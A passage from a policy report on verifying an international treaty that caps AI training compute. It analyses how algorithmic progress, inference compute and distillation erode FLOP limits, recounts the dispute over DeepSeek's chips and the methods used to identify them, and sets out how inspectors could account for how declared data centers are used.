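A government would also be a more capable opponent than most smugglers. Epoch AI could estimate the gray market because dealers advertised, and a state hiding chips from inspectors would not. But treaty inspectors could open boxes and demand factory records, which neither journalists nor Nvidia could do. Mandatory tracking under the Chip Security Act would be the first real test. If large-scale smuggling continued after a year or two of determined enforcement, it would be much harder to blame the earlier losses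 on neglect.

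## How better algorithms erode a limit set in computing power

Even a perfect count of chips would leave the objection about better algorithms, in which opponents of a treaty often run two claims together.

As researchers publish better algorithms and engineers take them from company to company, any fixed limit on computing power becomes too high. This happens in the open, so both governments can see roughly how much weaker the limit has become and negotiate a lower one.

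The other concern is secret progress. If one country's developers keep a better algorithm to themselves, they can stay within the limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. The other government cannot ask for a lower limit because it does not know it needs one.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain:

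compute-equivalent gain = training compute the old method needs ÷ training compute the new method needs for the same performance

If an old method takes 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one takes 2.5 × 10^23, the new method is four times as efficient. Developers rarely train large models with outdated methods just to make this comparison, so most estimates rely on models built for other purposes. Newer models generally used both more compute and better methods, which makes their effects hard to separate.

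In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well language models predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, or annual gains of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. Over the same period, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

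Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the estimate closer to the present and used tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Models soon outgrow any single test, so the researchers put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. A model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

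capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability additional compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and data but differ in compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

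That figure is very uncertain because k comes from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold annual gain, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Following the models with the best methods, which are not always the most capable, gives a central estimate of ninefold.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast developers catch up with an existing capability. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 tracked the least training compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average.

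A critic objected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had inflated these numbers by using enormous amounts of compute to reach a level first. The critic withdrew this objection after a new calculation without those models gave similar results. But the estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models may also score better because their developers trained them with these tests in mind. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 200-fold.

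Followers also catch up partly by distilling stronger models, which would not help anyone build the feared model first. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models, so the sixfold estimate better indicates when someone could first build that model under a limit. The higher figures are more relevant to how quickly smaller developers could copy it afterward.

### How fast a threshold would erode

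If the annual gain stays constant, the erosion is easy to calculate:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (annual gain)^t

For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the results after two years are:

| Annual gain | Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 1 MW |
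| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 360 | 0.5 MW |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 | 0.15 MW |

If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, work that now needs a 38 MW site would need only a 1 MW site after two years. Satellites could probably identify the larger site by its cooling equipment, but the smaller one would resemble a hospital or a supermarket. Chip accounting would also have to be more precise, because the number of chips that inspectors could safely miss in China would fall from 4,000 to about 110.

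After about three years of sixfold gains, even one of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored could train the same model in two years, if its memory were large enough.

To keep a limit equally strict, the two governments would have to halve it about every five months if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, or every seven or eight months if it grows threefold.

The calculation assumes that research continues at its old pace under a treaty, that new methods save as much in a run of 10^24 FLOP as in one of 10^26, and that a cheater knows all of them. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the threshold erodes more slowly. But the table also assumes that the cheater still uses H100s. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the real site could be smaller.

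A less alarming projection, by CNAS, is that the cost of training a model of a given capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, including savings from both cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

### Frontier models that used less than 10^26 FLOP

In the December 2026 Anthropic article that discussed pretraining loss, Kaplan also wrote about training compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reported Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

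Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned larger runs at the start of 2026 would have allowed all of these. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold to define frontier models, so their compute test would not cover some of the models legislators probably had in mind.

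The news worried some supporters of an agreement. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would make better algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the forecasters thought, more clusters are large enough to do so. Another participant in the discussion concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumes.

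Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since save about two-thirds of the compute. Building an equally good model would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and a better one would take more. These numbers are guesses, but Nesov is right that a model trained with little compute undermines a limit only if it can do what the limit was meant to prevent.

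The episode also shows how progress can go unnoticed. McCandlish said outsiders tended to overestimate how much compute Anthropic used. Nesov had estimated from prices and hardware that one generation of Claude Opus took about 50,000 H100s to train, but cut the figure to 25,000 after the announcement. Outsiders also learned only then about three unreleased Claude models. According to 机器之心, the best of them scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the company's best public model, Fable 5.2.

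Inspectors would have more information than Nesov did. With access to training records and the models themselves, they could discover that a modest run had produced a surprisingly capable model. If they saw only how much compute each run used, they would find nothing wrong.

The advantage from a secret method depends on how long it stays secret. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, developers whose private methods were eight months ahead would need about 3.3 times less compute than their rivals expected. That is far less than the 36-fold reduction from two years of public progress, and negotiators could partly allow for it by setting the limit lower at the start. But if a year's progress came in six months, the same lead would reduce the compute needed about elevenfold.

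Secret methods also make other evidence harder to interpret. When a rival produces a strong model with little declared compute, it may have better algorithms or hidden chips. Americans argued over which explanation was right when DeepSeek reported how cheaply it had trained its models.

### Reinforcement learning and extra computation at inference

Some of the largest recent gains came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Lorica attributes much of this 22-point gap to reinforcement learning. The gap is more than twice the one between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, also with almost no change in pretraining loss.

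Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers got this faster progress "essentially 'for free'", because their spending on compute grew no faster than before.

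Counting reinforcement learning toward a limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped most of the 2026 Claude models, because McCandlish's figures reportedly already include it. Current rules often miss other sources of capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. For instance, if a developer uses one model to write training data for another, a rule that counts only the second model's training will miss the compute used to write that data.

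A limit on training compute does not cover extra computation at inference. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better on hard problems when it writes more steps. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer from the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much, while the model's training compute remains 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The user can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result.

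Long reasoning requires more computing power each time a model uses it, unlike a better training method. Offering it to millions of customers would take a great many chips, but a government that wanted help with a few military or scientific problems would need far fewer. A limit on training alone would therefore do little to prevent such use by a government.

Inference also complicates measurements of progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that test scores depend on how much computing a model uses while answering. Their method does not count this computing, so some of the sixfold annual gain may come from developers moving computing from training to inference.

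### Whether a limit would also slow algorithmic progress

Supporters of compute limits reply that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute. Researchers test ideas by training many experimental models, and many ideas fail. A treaty that restricted computing power might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the treaty obsolete.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this reasoning into a model. Capability depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which improves as follows:

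rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β reflects the possibility that good ideas become harder to find. After enough time, the model settles into a simple pattern:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

One model of AI progress measures capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. The model implies that halving the growth of research compute, meaning training and experiments together, would also halve the growth of the time horizon. If human researchers are included in the model, the slowdown is slightly smaller, at about 45 percent. Under OpenAI's own projections of slower compute growth, the model predicts that month-long tasks will come within reach in 2033 instead of 2029.

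But a limit on individual training runs would not necessarily restrict E as well as C, because a company could obey the limit and use its other chips for more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With that value, stopping growth in C but not E would eliminate only about half of the growth in capability. Their equation implies that if the treaty also froze E, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. The reply is therefore much stronger for an agreement that restricts all research compute than for one that restricts only large runs.

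The evidence for the model is also limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested its prediction of a steady relationship between training compute and time horizon in two families of AI models. They found it broadly correct but do not consider this decisive. They also assume that progress depends on experiments and not on the supply of researchers, which rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve AI with a fixed number of chips.

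In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that other researchers had estimated for language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total.

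Most of the missing gain seemed to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The main one was the move from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the team's experiments, a transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. This change and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

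If new methods follow the same pattern, freezing the size of training runs would reduce what developers gain from them. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP could still be large enough to benefit, since it would be far larger than the runs Gundlach and colleagues studied. They trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. Their results also cover only pre-training up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now.

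Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the effect is large from one year to the next. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and, using better methods, another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the gain appears to be a little over threefold. If the company had used the new methods without increasing its compute, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. In that case, an agreement that froze compute would slow algorithmic progress only a little at first.

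The reply also weakens if AI can do more of the research. In a fall 2026 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (findings summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

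The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same boost from reinforcement learning, a year later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI assistance too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute reduces the share due to AI itself to less than half. Tadepalli's calculation uses this formula:

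software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The formula also implies that a treaty cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about a third of its former rate. AI would have to increase research labor between six- and sevenfold to make up the difference. But AI systems doing research also run on chips, so a limit on all computing would restrict this labor as well as the experiments, while a limit on single training runs would restrict neither.

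In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that if AI companies used no more than 15 percent of their compute to improve capabilities from January 2027 on, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, would be delayed by about a year. They consider that too short to make AI safe and would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

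## The dispute over how much computing power DeepSeek used

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests, and reported that training it had cost less than $6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. Investors apparently feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips.

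Some Americans credited DeepSeek with better algorithms. Others suspected that it had many more chips than it admitted, including some it could not legally buy. No agreement required DeepSeek to declare its chips, but treaty inspectors could face the same problem of telling better algorithms from hidden chips.

### The figures DeepSeek published

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stated that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers after the United States first restricted chip exports in October 2022. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and gave these costs:

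| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute therefore gives:

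6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Doing this in 2.664 million chip-hours would have required each chip to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's top speed in the usual 16-bit number format. With 2,048 chips, the whole job would have taken 57 days. Both figures are plausible for a well-run project. The run would have used a third of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP.

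The check does not rule out more training than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek did most of the calculations in an 8-bit format, in which the chips are up to twice as fast. Measured against that higher speed, the chips ran at only about a sixth of their capacity, so they could in principle have done a good deal more.

Most of the inputs also come from DeepSeek. Anyone can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders cannot confirm how many tokens it was trained on, as Amodei noted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. They also cannot confirm the chips or hours used. Carelessly invented figures would probably have been inconsistent, but someone careful could have used the same formula to make false figures fit together.

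Even if all the figures are accurate, they describe only one successful run. DeepSeek itself said that the total left out earlier research and test runs. No one can tell from the arithmetic whether DeepSeek had failed attempts, trained other models at the same time, used chips for something else, or used training data written by a stronger model.

### How V3 saved computing power

V3's biggest saving in computing comes from a design called mixture of experts. Large parts of the model consist of many small networks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and some shared experts process every token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computing to train, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it would probably have been more capable. The design works badly if the router keeps picking the same experts, because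 the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek's software made overused experts slightly less likely to be picked after each training step, and underused ones slightly more likely.

The experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computing. Its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips exchange data for one part of the work while they compute another. They also limited each token to four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest connections.

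The 8-bit format saves time and memory but is less precise. To limit the errors, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, so that an unusually large value would reduce precision only within its own group, and kept the most sensitive calculations in more precise formats. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with a 16-bit format.

Two other techniques do less to lower the cost of training. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several tokens ahead, so it may learn more from the same text. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the text the model has already read. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), this reduces the memory the record needs by about 93 percent. The reduction mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

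These techniques would affect a treaty in different ways. Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations needed for a given capability, so it weakens a limit set in FLOP. DualPipe and the 8-bit format leave the number of operations almost unchanged but let a developer complete them with fewer chips or in less time. A cheater who used them would still exceed the limit, but at a smaller site.

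V3's improvements are also evidence about the hardware DeepSeek used. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of them are ideal for chips with slow connections. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to spend months on such work. Allen thinks this strongly suggests that DeepSeek used many H800s and that H800s alone could train a model as good as V3. But it doesn't prove that DeepSeek had no other chips.

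### Claims that DeepSeek had more chips

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data supplier Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that it was his "understanding" that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s" and couldn't talk about them because of export controls (quoted in Zafar, *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work complied "fully" with the export rules, according to Saleem, in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

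About a week later, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis corrected Wang's claim. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. Allen's account of the estimate adds 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 A100s from the previous generation. Amodei had also said "50,000 H100s" in interviews and corrected himself in a footnote.

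The correction matters because most of these chips could have been legal. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023 and could still sell H20s when the estimate appeared. Only the H100s, a fifth of the Hopper chips, must have been contraband.

Patel and colleagues estimated the company's spending at about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million to operate them. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a measure of what V3 cost because it leaves out research, staff and the purchase of the hardware, which DeepSeek had never included. Patel and colleagues relied mostly on anonymous industry sources, but they also pointed to job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use.

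In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China announced an investigation titled "DeepSeek Unmasked" in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee's summary said that DeepSeek "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by evading export controls. In a 2026 report, the committee wrote without hedging that the investigation had "revealed" training on restricted chips. In one sense this was never in doubt, since DeepSeek openly said it used H800s, which have been restricted since 2023.

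A US official went further in June 2025, alleging that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centers there. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the official declined to say whether any of this evasion had worked. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the allegations, Air Freight News reported.

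Researchers at the University of Virginia, in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), looked for technical evidence of evasion and found none. They couldn't independently confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. To be more certain, they would have had to buy the same chips and repeat parts of the work, which they considered slow and expensive. They suggested looking instead at a company's power consumption, materials and staff.

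DeepSeek answered some of the questions in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s. The reinforcement learning would then have taken only about a twentieth as much chip time as training V3 itself. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives the length of the run as 80 hours, which would cost only $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* adds 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version. The two runs together would cost about $285,000, close to the published total.

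DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. That supports DeepSeek's account of these chips but doesn't show whether it also received smuggled ones.

The larger estimates are compatible with DeepSeek's account of V3. A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, and Amodei wrote that American developers, too, had many more chips than they used for their best-known models. To show that DeepSeek lied, a skeptic would need evidence that training V3 took more computing than it reported. Because the model's size is public, most of the extra computing would have to have been used to train on more tokens. If DeepSeek had run 10,000 H100s at the same efficiency for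 the same 57 days, it could have trained V3 on about 72 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### How unusual V3's efficiency was

If V3 was only as efficient as one would expect for its date, there is little left for hidden chips to explain. Amodei made this argument while taking DeepSeek's figures at face value. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the best American models of a year earlier, by an amount equal to about a twofold difference in cost. A model on the existing trend would then have cost one-eighth as much as those models:

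4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower capability) = 8

One of the American models was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, so V3 would have beaten this trend only if Sonnet had cost more than that. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best. He thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings.

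Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But unlike outsiders, he had also seen Anthropic's real costs. His guess of a fourfold annual gain is within the range of later research, and the sixfold estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues would make V3 look even less exceptional.

Others reached similar conclusions without his inside knowledge. Allen compared DeepSeek's models of January 2025 to the best American ones from the summer before. He found that some of DeepSeek's techniques were new and that American companies already knew others but had kept them private. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that developers elsewhere would use the new methods to build more powerful models rather than to buy fewer chips. It also notes that DeepSeek had named its limited access to chips as a serious obstacle. That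 complaint would be odd from a company with a large secret supply, although such a company would also have a reason to make it, since it would help hide the chips.

V3 is therefore good evidence that public progress in algorithms weakens a limit set in FLOP. But DeepSeek published its methods in detail and gave away the model, so V3 is poor evidence for the more worrying possibility that a country could use a secret algorithm to get around such a limit.

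### Distillation

A third explanation is distillation. DeepSeek may have trained V3 partly on the outputs of stronger models, and its figures don't include the compute used to train those models.

DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, using outputs from a model in the R1 series to improve reasoning during V3's final training stage. The figure it reported for that stage, 5,000 chip-hours, is low partly because the R1-series model had already learned the skill.

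DeepSeek is also accused of distilling American models, meaning training on their outputs, against their owners' terms. Patel and colleagues thought some of its data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, and Dodge and Hochberg call training on Western outputs "almost certain", without giving evidence specific to V3. The University of Virginia researchers considered distillation likely, mainly because the alternative is to pay people to write and rate large numbers of realistic conversations. They proposed testing for it by distilling several known models into newly trained ones, identifying the language patterns each known model leaves behind, and looking for the same patterns in the suspect model. They thought even this would probably not provide certainty.

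In *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying other models' reasoning, but they acknowledged that V3 had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. This kind of accidental copying is hard to distinguish from a small amount of deliberate distillation.

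For a limit on computing, the amounts involved are strikingly small. DeepSeek taught several smaller models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training a model with 70 billion parameters on all of them would take:

6 × 70 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a two-thousandth of V3's pre-training. A cluster of 16 H100s could finish a run of this size in three days, and MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest proposal so far, would leave it unmonitored.

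Distillation mainly helps followers, but it could undermine a treaty in two situations. If companies kept running models that exceeded the new limit, anyone with enough access could copy part of those models' ability into models that complied. A government with a powerful secret model could also use it to train a smaller one, then declare only the smaller model's training run. Inspectors would see a modest amount of computing and a surprisingly good model, as outsiders did with V3. A rule that counted the computing used to generate training data would capture little of the total, because nearly all of it went into training the stronger model. Inspectors would need to know where the data came from.

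### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

A more specific allegation came in December 2025, when The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries had reportedly installed the chips in countries where they were legal, waited for server companies to inspect them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such accounts "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

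In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official said DeepSeek would try to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official would not say how DeepSeek got the chips and that neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The official also accused DeepSeek of distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

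DeepSeek released two versions of V4 in April, and the first public technical evidence in the dispute came in November. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue describes how to infer from a published model which chip it was trained on. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Faint traces of these numbers survive training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces.

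V3 matched Hopper chips, and both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. With so many combinations, DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above the noise, but the strongest match for each suspect model was at least 49 standard deviations above.

DePue cautions that the traces show only which chip created the model's starting values. It is natural to infer that the same kind of chip did the training, but the traces don't prove it. They also don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, so DeepSeek might have rented them abroad. For V3, the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the original dispute.

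DePue also repeated the consistency check and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. The larger V4 model would have needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. If a Blackwell chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, that run took roughly 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as V3 but only a tenth of 10^26.

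DeepSeek may soon rely less on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Industry sources say DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The training would use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

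So far, Huawei's chips have done better at running models than at training them. A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend chips for the later stages of training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to the Shenzhen government's account in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). But *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, which is far more complex than running models. If V5 does run on Ascend chips, American sales records will contain no information about its training, and DePue's method, which looks for Nvidia's patterns, may find nothing either.

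### What inspectors could have settled

For almost two years, companies, journalists and a congressional committee have tried to find out how many chips DeepSeek has. The public estimates still depend largely on unnamed sources. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the differences between them are decisive:

| Chips available for training | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported | Almost 4 years |
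| The 20,000 H100s and H800s in Patel and colleagues' estimate | 5 months |
| The 50,000 H100s in Wang's claim | 2 months |

DeepSeek could hardly have broken such a limit with only the first of these stocks, but it could have done so with either of the others and still had time to train V3. Outsiders found good reasons to believe DeepSeek's account of one training run, but they couldn't rule out an undisclosed second one.

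Hawks can also point out that the best technical evidence came late and by luck. DePue published seven months after V4's release, using a method that works only on models whose parameters anyone can download. A secret military model would not meet that condition. Now that the method is public, developers who want to hide their hardware can presumably take precautions against it.

Verification researchers can reply that nobody in this dispute had the access an agreement would provide. Inspectors at DeepSeek could have counted its chips, compared serial numbers with Nvidia's records and read the logs of every large job, including the experiments that DeepSeek left out of its total. Even limited access helped the House Select Committee on China. According to a letter from the committee, documents it demanded from Nvidia showed that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek improve R1 considerably,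 a fact that none of the public estimates of DeepSeek's chips had revealed.

Inspectors would have had more trouble finding chips held elsewhere. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer and kept them in several places, so an inspection of DeepSeek's offices and main data center might have missed some. Amodei argued that export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, because a country could hide $1 billion of economic activity but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. His argument is less reassuring for a treaty, because at Rahman's prices the 29,000 H100s for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost only about $1.5 billion, close to the amount he said a country could hide.

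## Checking how declared data centers are used

An inspector who had counted all of DeepSeek's chips would still have needed to find out what they were computing, and the same would be true at any data center a country declared. Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s, and its operator says they are all answering customers' questions. Those chips provide 36.5 million chip-days a year. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million, so it would use 8 percent of the site's capacity for the year.

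*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check the entries and work out how much chip time remains unexplained:

unverified chip time = number of chips × time − chip time that inspectors have verified

In the example, inspectors would have to verify more than 92 percent of the chip time to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and more than 99.2 percent to rule out one of 10^25.

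Workload verification answers the objection that a country could misuse its declared data centers. It can't find secret sites, where inspectors have no registers or sensors. It also doesn't address secret algorithms, because a developer with a better algorithm could run the job openly and stay under the limit. But it would force a cheater to find a separate stock of chips, which chip accounting might expose.

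### Inspectors and usage logs

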